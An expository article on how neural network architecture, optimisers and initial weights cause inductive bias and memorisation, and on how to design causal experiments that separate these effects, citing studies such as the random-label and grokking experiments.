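# How neural network architecture causes inductive bias, and how to test it on the memorisation of training examples

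## Inductive bias, architecture and memorisation

In machine learning, inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. A neural network is a learner in the form of a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Engineers choose the network's architecture before training, including its layers, the connections between them, which connections share weights, the activation functions and the normalisation.

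Two networks with different architectures can learn different things from identical data. They can also differ in how much they memorise, meaning how much they store individual training examples as well as, or instead of, the pattern those examples share. These differences are easy to observe, but identifying which design decision causes them, and how, takes much more work.

### Why the data leave the solution open

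Suppose the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has one training example, the input (1, 1) with target output 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). For the new input (1, 0), these weights give outputs of 1, 2 and 5, and the training data gives no reason to prefer one over another.

A second example, such as (1, 0) giving 1, would determine both weights, but only because the formula is restricted to weighted sums. Infinitely many curved functions fit the same two examples and disagree elsewhere. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes the general point that any data set can be fitted perfectly by functions that differ on new cases, so a learner needs a restriction or preference from outside the data.

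*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) describes inductive bias as what lets an algorithm prioritise one solution independently of the observed data, following a usage that goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) formally defines an algorithm's inductive bias as a minimal set of assumptions B such that, for every input x, the algorithm's prediction follows deductively from B, the training data D and x. In the small case, "the output is a weighted sum with equal weights" could serve as B. Together with the one training example, it implies the weights (1, 1) and therefore every prediction.

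An architecture can impose an assumption of this sort outright. If the architecture makes both inputs share one weight, only (1, 1) remains. If it instead leaves out the connection to the second input, only (2, 0) remains. The two architectures therefore give different answers for (1, 0) from the same data.

### The basic architectures

In a **fully connected network** (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a separate weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. Battaglia and colleagues call the inductive bias of such a layer very weak, because any input can combine with any other and the layer doesn't reuse weights.

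A **convolutional network** (CNN) passes a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. Each output depends only on a limited neighbourhood of the input (locality), and the same weights apply at every position (weight sharing). *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a CNN as an MLP with some weights removed and others forced to be equal, the same two operations as in the small case above. Locality and weight sharing suit photographs because neighbouring pixels vary together and an edge looks much the same anywhere in the image.

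A **recurrent network** processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step it uses the same weights to combine the current input with a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the earlier inputs. Those inputs can affect the current step only through the hidden state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a common variant with gates that control what the state keeps and discards.

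The **transformer**, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for translation, has no such bottleneck. In its self-attention layers, each position in a sequence takes a weighted average over other positions, using weights that the network computes from the content of each input. In an encoder, a position can draw on every position in the previous layer. In a decoder, which generates text, a mask blocks later positions. Self-attention does not itself account for order, so designers add an explicit code for each position. After self-attention, a small fully connected network processes each position separately.

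A **mixture of experts** replaces that small network with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The model can then hold many more weights without using all of them on every input. The router also influences which weights a training example changes.

These descriptions cover what each architecture permits or forbids, but they are a weaker guide to what a trained network does. Translation equivariance, for example, means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way. Wilson cites a 2023 result by Gruver and colleagues in which trained vision transformers were more translation equivariant than CNNs, even though weight sharing builds the property into CNNs. In practice, sampling artefacts inside a CNN break the symmetry, and a transformer can learn it from data.

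### Gradient descent and initial weights

Training aims to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates the direction in which changing the weights slightly would reduce the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the direction from a few examples at a time. Engineers normally draw the initial weights at random.

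When several solutions fit the training examples, the starting point and the direction of the steps can determine which one training reaches, even if all of them are reachable in principle. In the earlier example with two free weights, the input (1, 1) should give 2. The two inputs are equal, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), it stops at (1, 1). Starting from (1, 0), it stops at (1.5, 0.5), and the model then outputs 1.5 instead of 1 for the new input (1, 0).

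*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) shows which solution SGD finds for a linear model. The n training inputs form a matrix X with one row per example and d columns, and the desired outputs form a vector y. If d is larger than n and the rows are independent, Xw = y has infinitely many solutions for the weights w. Each SGD step adds a multiple of some training input to w, so a run that starts from zero can only reach weights of the form w = Xᵀα. Substituting this into Xw = y gives XXᵀα = y, which has exactly one solution for α. The resulting w has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of all the solutions to Xw = y. However, a solution with a larger norm can have a lower test error. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm from about 220 to 390 while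 the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish restriction biases, which exclude solutions, from preference biases, which rank the solutions that remain. Architecture can cause either. A stack of linear layers with no narrow layer in between can express essentially the same functions as one linear layer, so stacking excludes no solutions. But gradient descent follows a different path when it trains the stack, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) found in *Identity Crisis* that it arrives at different solutions.

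*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the bias comes from the initial weights. It uses meta-learning, which tunes the starting weights on many related tasks so that a network can learn a new one quickly. The hardest image task was to tell apart 20 handwritten characters from five examples of each. Starting from random weights, a CNN reached 73.6% accuracy after 200 training steps and a transformer reached 11.9%. Starting from meta-learned weights, the CNN reached 94.9% after a single step and the transformer reached 89.6%.

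The experiment by Bencomo and colleagues shows that a bias one would naturally attribute to an architecture may come from the architecture together with its usual random initialisation. Their conclusion that architecture is a weak constraint goes further than their results support. The LSTM still reached only 26.0%, and when the meta-training covered ancient alphabets alone, the CNN still reached 89.8% while the transformer dropped to 55.4%. The method also tunes the size and direction of the training step, and the tuned weights carry information from all the other tasks.

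### The random-label experiment

The modern debate about architecture, inductive bias and memorisation starts from a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and the other settings the same. Random labels have no relation to the pictures for a network to learn, so one might expect training to stall.

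A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights, fitted 100% of the training labels, whether they were true or random. On new photographs, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on random ones. An MLP with three hidden layers also fitted both sets of labels completely. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The networks could even fit labels to images of pure noise.

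Capacity, the range of data sets that a learner can fit, was the same in both runs, but performance on new photographs differed, so capacity alone cannot explain why networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this was a problem for the classical account, which guarantees that training error will resemble test error if the set of functions the learner can reach is small enough. The network fitted random labels almost perfectly, which should not have happened if gradient descent reached only a small set of the functions that the architecture can express.

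Explicit regularisation, meaning measures added to discourage overfitting, does not explain why networks generalise. When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random image cropping, its test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

Wilson's reply is that none of this needed new theory. A flexible learner with a soft preference for simple solutions will fit noise when there is only noise and find the pattern when there is one. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that is not a neural network, reproduces the CIFAR-10 result. Wilson also points to an older bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

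R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here R(h) is the expected error of solution h on new data, R̂(h) is its error on n training examples, Δ is the range of the error measure, and P(h) is the prior weight of h, chosen before seeing the data. The bound does not depend on the number of functions the network could express, so a solution with a high prior weight and a low training error has a low bound on its expected error, however large the network is.

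Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such a bound is tight only if the solutions that fit the data have high prior weight, which is an assumption about the problem. Calling the preferred solutions "simple" does not justify that assumption. They seem to be right, but the disagreement has limited bearing on the study of architecture, because both sides explain generalisation by a preference among solutions that fit, and neither derives that preference from particular parts of a network's design. Zhang and colleagues had already conceded that their analysis of SGD does not explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

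### Copying an example and learning a rule

Informally, a model has memorised an example if it gets the example right only because it was trained on it. Researchers make this definition exact by comparing models trained with and without the example. A model that has learned a rule would get the example right without training on it.

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to output whatever image they receive, using a single training image, a handwritten 7. A network can reach zero training error either by copying every input pixel to the output or by producing the same 7 for any input. Only a test on a different image can distinguish the two solutions. They obtained both, depending on the architecture.

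With larger data sets, learning a general pattern and memorising examples are rarely mutually exclusive, and a network may well do both. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Accuracy on new photographs declined gradually as the share of random labels rose. The networks had learned the pattern that remained in the data and also memorised the exceptions. Theoretical work by Bartlett and colleagues, which Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise, finds the same division in linear models, where the learned function is the sum of a smooth part that predicts well and a spiky part that passes through the individual training points.

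A language model trained on real text can predict most sentences from regularities of grammar and usage, but no regularity predicts a particular person's telephone number, so the model has to store the number to reduce its training loss on that line. Fitting arbitrary labels also involves more than storage. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks learn properties of the images themselves even when the labels are random, and that this can help or hurt when they later train on new images.

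### Three kinds of knowledge about an architecture

Studies of architecture and inductive bias can support three different claims. The first is that two architectures differ in what they learn. The second is that changing a single component, with the rest held fixed, changes the bias. The third identifies the mechanism, which is the intermediate property through which the component has its effect. People often infer one of these claims from the one before it, and the CIFAR-10 results illustrate why they should not.

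Without cropping or weight decay, the small Inception network scored 85.75% on new photographs and the three-layer MLP scored 52.39%. Both had fitted all the training labels, and they had similar numbers of weights (1.65 and 1.74 million), so training produced very different solutions in the two networks. Inception has local filters, shared weights, more layers, parallel pathways, downsampling and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's responses within each small batch of examples. The MLP has none of the convolutional parts. Its initial learning rate was also lower (0.01, against 0.1 for Inception), which is a confounder. Because all these differences were present at once, the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the 33-point gap.

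Zhang and colleagues did isolate one component by removing batch normalisation from Inception and leaving everything else in place. Test accuracy fell to 82.00%, while the network still fit the training labels perfectly. Batch normalisation therefore can't explain the larger gap between Inception and the MLP, because Inception without it still beats the MLP by almost 30 points. This is the right type of evidence because only one component changes, but it is thin. There is a single figure for each condition and no measure of how much it would vary from one random start to another.

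It is still unclear how batch normalisation has this effect. It might steady training and so lead gradient descent to a different solution; Zhang and colleagues observed steadier training. Or it might help because the network's response to each example depends on the other examples in the batch, which adds noise and could make single examples harder to memorise. Both explanations are consistent with a drop from 85.75% to 82.00%, but they predict different results if one steadied training by some other means, or kept the normalisation and removed the noise.

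### Who needs the answer

Privacy and copyright are the most immediate reasons to study how architecture affects memorisation. A model that reproduces a medical record or a page of a novel can harm someone. To prevent this, a developer needs to know whether a design change would reduce the copying or only coincided with less of it in one comparison. Model designers have the same problem when they move a component from one network to another, because the conditions that made it useful may no longer hold.

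Some safety researchers use inductive bias more speculatively, to predict how a model will behave in situations its training data do not cover. Two models with the same training performance may act differently in those situations, so these researchers try to infer which behaviour is more likely from the kinds of solution that networks tend to learn. A ranking of existing architectures helps little with this, because the inference has to extend to cases where nobody has data yet, and only a tested mechanism justifies extending it that far.

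## Stating the causal claim and holding the rest of training fixed

The sentence "architecture B memorises more than architecture A" can be a description of two trained networks or a causal claim about how memorisation would change if a researcher replaced A with B. To test the causal claim, the researcher has to specify the component that changes, the outcome, the training data, the training recipe and the population of random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, so it determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

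A specific version of the claim might concern a small transformer trained for 20,000 steps on 50,000 text passages with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and includes weight decay. The claim, which an experiment could show to be false, would be that moving the normalisation layer from after self-attention to before it raises the share of training passages the model can reproduce word for word, on average over seeds.

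### The effect as a difference between two interventions

Call the memorisation score M and the training recipe r. The effect of replacing A with B under that recipe is

effect(r) = E[M | do(B), r] − E[M | do(A), r]

Here E is the average over seeds. The notation do(B), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the researcher sets the architecture to B. The average score of published networks with architecture B is a different quantity, because their developers also chose the optimiser, learning rate and data, often to suit that architecture.

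*Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* (Wankmüller, 2022) defines the effect of a language-processing method by comparing two runs of the same training pipeline, one with method A and one with method B. A researcher can do both because the first run has no influence on the second, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and go without it. The difference in expected results is the individual effect for that pipeline. The average effect is the mean of these differences over a stated population of pipelines, which may vary in their other methods and in how they divide the data. A researcher who cannot run every pipeline twice can assign each one to A or B at random, so that the other choices do not vary systematically with the architecture.

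A causal relationship can also hold for a single input. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) uses similar notation for the effect of a training setting, such as the choice of optimiser, on the prediction for one input. Measuring effects on single inputs is useful for studying memorisation because architecture B might store more telephone numbers than architecture A but fewer poems, and the average effect could then be zero.

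Wankmüller also criticises a common significance test that resamples the test set but keeps the two trained models fixed. The test can show that one model beats another, but not that the method behind it is better, because retraining with either method would give a slightly different model.

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with the same recipe and 100 different random seeds. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. On a smaller set of new photographs, the standard deviation was 0.23 points, and a different seed scored highest.

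Memorisation scores may vary more between seeds than accuracy does, so a study has to measure their spread too. If the standard deviation between seeds is σ and each architecture gets n seeds, the standard error of the difference between the architectures' mean scores is σ√(2/n). With σ = 0.05, three seeds per architecture give a standard error of 0.041, which is nearly as large as a true effect of 0.05. Eight seeds reduce it to 0.025.

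### An invented example

Suppose researchers have trained two architectures with two optimisers and averaged the memorisation scores over many seeds:

| | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Architecture B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Someone who compares only A trained with SGD and B trained with AdamW will find a difference of 0.25 and may attribute all of it to the architecture. The full table shows that B scores just 0.05 more than A under either optimiser. The other 0.20 comes from the optimiser, which is a confounder because it changed along with the architecture and also affects memorisation. Training time can confound comparisons of image diffusion models in the same way.

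Differences between architectures in real comparisons may be partly due to the optimiser. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the choice of optimiser affects which solution a network reaches as well as how quickly it gets there. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) treats the learning rate and regularisation as sources of inductive bias alongside architecture. Wightman and colleagues note that convolutional networks are usually trained with SGD, and transformers with AdamW or a similar method. Published results therefore tend to cover only two of the four combinations of architecture and optimiser.

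If the score for B with AdamW were 0.50 instead of 0.35, replacing A with B would add 0.05 under SGD and 0.20 under AdamW. Architecture and optimiser would then interact, so there would be no single architecture effect. The average effect would depend on the share of runs using each optimiser. It would be 0.125 for an even split and 0.185 if nine runs in ten used AdamW.

Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. In the original table, B's score is 1.5 times A's under SGD and about 1.17 times A's under AdamW, so the effect is constant as a difference but not as a ratio. After the change, the ratios are fairly close, at 1.5 and 1.67, even though the difference has quadrupled. A reversal, in which B memorised more than A under one optimiser and less under the other, would remain an interaction on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

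Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found a reversal of this sort between activation functions. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to get new examples right only much later. Manir and Rupa trained four-layer MLPs with ReLU or with GELU, a smoother activation function, using five seeds for each. Under one training recipe, none of the five GELU networks grokked, but two of the five ReLU networks did. Under another, all ten networks grokked, and the GELU networks generalised an average of 45,600 steps after fitting the training data, compared with 196,800 for the ReLU networks.

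Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to an interaction between activation function and weight decay, but the learning rate and network width also changed. A separate experiment partly supports them. The wider GELU networks, trained with the higher learning rate, could no longer fit the training data once weight decay rose to the level of the first recipe. They report no ReLU networks in that condition, so it is unclear whether ReLU would have done better.

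An interaction between architecture and optimiser can also change which optimiser ranks highest. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) compares optimisers on a version of the language model GPT-2 with 160 million weights and either 12 or 6 attention heads, which are parallel self-attention operations within a layer. The comparison uses an exponent that describes how the network's internal representations scale, and the optimiser that gave the largest exponent depended on the number of heads. This result is not about memorisation, but it is a reason not to test a component under one optimiser and assume that the result holds for others.

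### Matching size, computation or training loss

Two architectures rarely have the same number of weights, the same amount of compute and the same training loss all at once, so a researcher has to decide which of these to match.

The argument for matching the number of weights, or parameters, is that a network stores what it has learned in them. If B has twice as many weights as A, it might memorise more because it has more storage, however its layers are arranged. Matching computation makes more sense for a developer who has a fixed amount of computation available and wants to know which design to use.

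These two rules can give opposite answers for a mixture of experts. It has many more weights than an ordinary transformer that does the same computation per word, but does much less computation than one with the same number of weights. It could memorise more than the first transformer and less than the second.

Wightman and colleagues' figures show how far the rules agree for image networks. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights and needs 4.1 billion operations per image. ViT-S, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, has 22.0 million weights and needs 4.6 billion operations, so the two are close on both measures. EfficientNetV2-rw-S has 23.9 million weights but needs 8.8 billion operations, partly because it takes larger images. Similar operation counts don't guarantee similar running times either. On the same type of processor, ResNet-50 handled about 2,540 images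 per second and ViT-S about 1,760.

Comparing networks at the same training loss fits the definition of inductive bias most closely, because the definition concerns solutions that fit the data equally well. Suppose network A reaches a loss of 0.1 after 10,000 steps and network B reaches it after 30,000. If both stop at 10,000 steps, B may have memorised less only because it has learned less overall. Stopping each network at a loss of 0.1 avoids this, but B will then have made three times as many passes over the training data.

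A more serious difficulty is that the architecture partly determines the training loss, and memorising examples is one way to lower that loss. Suppose B reaches a lower loss than A because it memorises more. Stopping B early, at A's loss, then removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. In causal terms, the loss is a possible mediator, and holding a mediator fixed blocks the part of the effect that passes through it.

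The safest approach is to record memorisation and training loss throughout training and compare the whole curves. If B memorises more than A at every step and at every level of loss, the conclusion is the same whether the researcher matches the models by step or by loss. If the two comparisons give different results, both belong in the report.

### One recipe or a retuned one

A researcher also has to choose between giving both architectures the same training recipe and tuning the recipe for each. Wightman and colleagues point out that the best recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, so a shared recipe can favour one side even though it seems fairer. Their results for ResNet-50 and ViT-S, two networks of similar size, show how much the choice of recipe matters.

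| Recipe | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ViT-S minus ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each network's earlier published recipe | 76.1% | 79.8% | +3.7 |
| A1, 600 epochs | 80.4% | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| A2, 300 epochs, tuned for ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% | −0.3 |
| T2, 300 epochs, tuned for ViT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% | +1.2 |
| A3, 100 epochs on smaller images | 78.1% | 73.8% | −4.3 |

The training recipe changes both the size and the direction of the difference in ImageNet accuracy. The gap of 0.3 points under A2 is weak evidence by itself. If each network's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The gaps under T2 and A3 are much too large to be explained by variation between seeds. The result also depends on the test set, since ViT-S was ahead under both A2 and T2 on the smaller set of new photographs.

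Keeping one recipe is better for studying a mechanism, because it isolates the component's effect. Retuning is better for predicting what will happen when developers adopt a design, since they will retune it anyway. For example, with recipe A2 for ResNet-50 and T2 for ViT-S, the transformer leads by 0.5 points, which is the combined effect of changing the architecture and the recipe.

Retuning carries an extra risk in a study of memorisation. Developers normally tune for accuracy, and the most accurate recipe for B might use more epochs or less weight decay than the one for A. B could then memorise more because of its recipe, and the researcher might wrongly attribute the difference to the architecture.

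Wankmüller suggests using less compute to find the best settings and more to repeat training, and considers a method's average over a range of settings more scientifically informative than its best result. For a causal account of architecture, the best use of compute is probably to train both designs under each of several recipes. The researcher can then measure the effect of architecture under each shared recipe, see whether that effect depends on the recipe, and still compare the designs at their own best settings.

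### Why "convolutional against transformer" is too coarse

Matching training recipes exactly cannot separate the effects of components that change together, as they did between Inception and the MLP. Wankmüller distinguishes a method that is one value of a single variable from a broad method, such as a family of architectures, that is a set of variables. Replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-S changes the locality of the connections, the type of normalisation, the activation function, how the network reduces image resolution, and how it represents position. Five choices with two options each define 32 possible networks, and the comparison uses only two.

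The difference between those two networks is still a causal effect, and it is useful to anyone choosing between them as wholes. But one component could have a large effect that another cancels out.

Some components also exist in only one family of architectures. Wankmüller requires that every member of the population could receive either method, but a convolutional network has no attention heads, so a claim about the number of heads can apply only to networks with attention. To compare families, researchers have to build intermediate designs, such as a transformer in which each position can attend only to its neighbours.

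### The attempt to separate architecture from optimiser in grokking

Manir and Rupa tried to remove such confounders from the claim that transformers grok more slowly than MLPs. They trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. They used 1,882 of the 9,409 possible pairs for training and counted the steps between a network reaching 99% accuracy on those pairs and reaching 99% on the rest. That interval is roughly how long the network has memorised its examples without having learned the rule.

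Their estimate of the architecture's effect changed several times. An early comparison put the transformer's delay at 2.18 times the MLP's. After they corrected the settings, the delay was 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the MLP, a ratio of 1.11. Their abstract cites this figure as evidence that the gap largely disappears "under matched hyperparameters". They then tuned the weight decay separately for each architecture, which gave 50,800 steps for the transformer and 26,800 for the MLP, a ratio of 1.90. They call this their definitive comparison. When the task was multiplication instead of addition, the ratio was 1.42.

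The hyperparameters did not match in the ordinary sense, since every MLP trained with SGD and every transformer with AdamW, and the learning rates and weight decay also differed. In the invented table, the experiment fills only the cells for A with SGD and B with AdamW. Manir and Rupa acknowledge among their limitations that fully isolating architecture from optimisation remains an open challenge. They say that transformers need AdamW to grok reliably, which would explain an empty cell for the transformer with SGD. Training an MLP with AdamW would still have shown the effect of architecture under AdamW, although not the interaction between architecture and optimiser.

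The tuned comparison is also statistically weak. The transformer's average delay was 50,800 steps both before and after tuning, so the entire change in the ratio came from the MLP. In the initial search with three seeds, the transformer's best setting gave a delay of 24,000 steps, slightly less than the MLP's 25,333. With five seeds, the same setting gave 50,800, with a standard deviation of 38,745. The difference of 24,000 steps between the architectures has a standard error of roughly 17,600, so chance could easily have produced it. The study's evidence that weight decay strongly affects grokking is much better than its evidence for any particular ratio between transformers and MLPs. Its comparison of depths is also weak, because the deepest network is wider and has extra stabilising components.

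### Changing the initial weights

Initial weights are part of the training recipe, but a researcher cannot give a convolutional network and a transformer the same ones, because the two have different sets of weights. The researcher can only use the same procedure to choose them. Bencomo and colleagues compared two such procedures, ordinary random initialisation and meta-learning, in four architectures and three tasks. They meta-trained 430 models. For each architecture, they tried 16 combinations of depth and width, kept the one that performed best on validation tasks, and repeated the process with ten seeds.

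One of the tasks was concept learning. The objects in it vary in colour, shape, size and pattern, which gives 16 possible objects, and the network has to infer a rule that combines some of these features. With five labelled images to learn from, the average accuracies were:

| Architecture | Random initial weights, 200 steps | Meta-learned initial weights, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.635 | 0.823 |
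| CNN | 0.717 | 0.842 |
| LSTM | 0.715 | 0.849 |
| Transformer | 0.716 | 0.858 |

The range narrowed from 8.2 percentage points to 3.5, which Bencomo and colleagues take as evidence that meta-learning reduces the influence of architecture. But almost all of the original range comes from the MLP. The other three architectures differed by at most 0.2 points with random weights and by up to 1.6 points after meta-learning.

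How much the gap between architectures narrowed also depends on the scale used to measure it. With random weights, the worst architecture made 1.29 times as many errors as the best, and with meta-learned weights it made 1.25 times as many. With ten examples, the ratio fell from 1.42 to 1.20, and with fifteen it was about 1.25 in both conditions. Meta-learning clearly made every architecture more accurate, but the evidence that it reduced the effect of architecture is weaker.

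In another task, the networks had to infer a remainder function, such as the remainder after division by 8, from noisy examples. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on odd divisors and tested on even ones. With 20 examples in image form and one training step from random weights, the transformer had the lowest mean squared error of the four architectures (16.2, against 42.0 for the CNN). With meta-learned initial weights, all the errors were far lower, but the transformer's was the highest (2.5, against 1.2 for the CNN). This reversal means that architecture and initial weights interact on any scale used to measure error.

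The networks failed on tests that were further from the meta-training tasks. After meta-training on divisors from 1 to 20, every architecture had an error below 0.3 on those divisors and above 50 on divisors from 21 to 40. With 100 examples in image form, the meta-learned networks had errors from 53.9 to 92.2 after ten steps, while randomly initialised ones had errors from 29.2 to 49.0. The LSTM, which had the highest error, kept fitting curves that resembled its meta-training functions.

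These experiments show that the effect of architecture depends on the network's initial weights and on the task. The effect is equally real under random initialisation and meta-learning, but random initialisation is the relevant condition for most networks that developers train from scratch. The randomly initialised networks used the depths and widths that performed best with meta-learning, which may not be best for ordinary training. Because the four architectures differ in several components at once, we cannot tell from the results which component interacts with the initial weights. The study did not measure memorisation of individual training examples.

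### Changing the recipe within one architecture

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, avoid some of these problems by keeping the architecture fixed and changing one number in the loss of a language model:

L = (1 − α) L_standard + α L_sharpened

The standard term is the usual loss for predicting the next piece of text. The sharpened term is the same loss after dividing the network's output scores by 0.1, which makes the differences between them ten times larger before they become probabilities. This pushes the network harder to score the correct continuation above every alternative. Raising α from 0 to 1 shifts the weight from the standard term to the sharpened one.

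They applied this to six language models with 82 million to 27 billion weights. For each of five question-answering benchmarks, they inserted 50 questions with their answers into the training text, repeated them several times, and held out 950 other questions. They kept each model's training text, optimiser and number of steps the same at every value of α, and ran each condition with three seeds. Accuracy on the inserted questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the held-out questions hardly changed. For example, the smallest version of GPT-2 scored 45.8% on the held-out questions from the science benchmark ARC at α = 0 and 46.1% at α = 1.

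This is good evidence that the loss affects memorisation in each of these models. As a supporting check, Zhang and Emami measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and found that the gap between unseen and seen text shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as α rose. They interpret a smaller gap as stronger memorisation. But memorising the seen text should lower its perplexity and widen the gap, so this result does not obviously confirm the others.

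Zhang and Emami make controlled comparisons only within an architecture and interpret differences between architectures qualitatively. This caution is justified because the two largest models began as publicly released models that may already have been trained on the benchmark questions, while the smaller ones were trained from scratch or continued from earlier training. Even so, they conclude that larger models respond more strongly to α. The average slope of accuracy on the inserted questions against α was 0.206 for the largest model and 0.097 for the smallest.

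Their figures fit that conclusion within each family of models but not across families. The average slope rises with size from 0.097 to 0.119 in the two GPT-2 models, and from 0.173 to 0.197 to 0.206 in the three OPT models. TinyLLaMA has more than four times as many weights as the smallest OPT model, but its average slope is only 0.109. The difference could come from the architecture, the earlier training or the way each model splits text into pieces. To test whether architecture is responsible, a researcher would have to train both designs from random weights on the same text, split in the same way, and then vary α in each.

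## Measuring an inductive bias

Inductive bias is hard to measure because any one experiment covers only a few of the functions a network could learn. Researchers have tried to measure it by counting training examples, sampling random weights, calculating the eigenvalues of a kernel and searching for functions that a network generalises well.

### Counting the examples a network needs

The most direct way to measure an inductive bias is to count how many training examples a network needs to learn a chosen target function. The researcher sets an acceptable test error, trains the network on sets of increasing size with several random seeds for each size, and records the smallest size at which the average error is acceptable. A network that needs fewer examples has a bias better suited to that target.

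Suppose the target is the sum of 100 independent, normally distributed inputs. A linear model with one weight shared by all the inputs can learn it exactly from one example, while a linear model with a separate weight for each input needs 100. If gradient descent starts with these separate weights at zero, each example removes on average 1% of the original squared error, so 90 examples leave 10% of it. If the target is instead the first input alone, the model with separate weights needs just as many examples, but the model with a shared weight never learns it.

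The count therefore measures how well a network suits one task. Theorems about convolutional networks give such counts for particular image tasks, but they don't rank architectures in general. A count also doesn't measure what the network learned from too few examples.

A version that takes less compute fixes the number of training examples and compares the networks' errors. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, trained a four-layer CNN and a fully connected network with one hidden layer on 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two groups. The CNN had the lower error on MNIST (2.3% against 3.1%) and CIFAR-10 (32.0% against 34.1%). On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the errors were almost equal (7.1% for the CNN against 7.0%).

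### Sampling random weights

A researcher can also measure a bias without training the network, by drawing its weights at random many times and recording which function it computes each time. The share of draws that produce a function f is that function's prior probability, P(f).

Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for a ReLU network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. Some functions appeared very often, whereas if all of them were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), which is about 1.1% for the most common function and 0.0011% for the thousandth.

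The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by how well a standard compression algorithm, Lempel-Ziv, can shorten the string. A result from algorithmic information theory limits the probability of a function with complexity K(f):

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra units of complexity lower the limit by a factor of 1,024. Because this is only an upper limit, a simple function can still be rare.

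The prior predicts the result of training if training selects among the functions that fit the data in proportion to their prior probabilities. Training would then end at a function f that fits the training set S with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. If only two functions fit, with prior probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷, training would find the first a thousand times as often as the second.

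Researchers can also use P(S) to compare architectures, because a higher P(S) gives a lower upper bound on the expected test error. For the CNN on MNIST, Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained a bound of 13.4%, which corresponds to a P(S) of roughly e⁻¹⁴⁰⁰. This is too small to estimate by sampling, so they approximated the network with a Gaussian process. The bound was lower for the CNN than for the fully connected network on all three data sets, including Fashion-MNIST, where the actual errors were almost equal. The bound is therefore too loose to predict small differences in error between architectures.

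Testing whether the prior matters for trained networks requires changing it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using ten-layer networks with tanh, an activation function that maps any input to a value between −1 and 1. Raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions. They trained the networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference generalised much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

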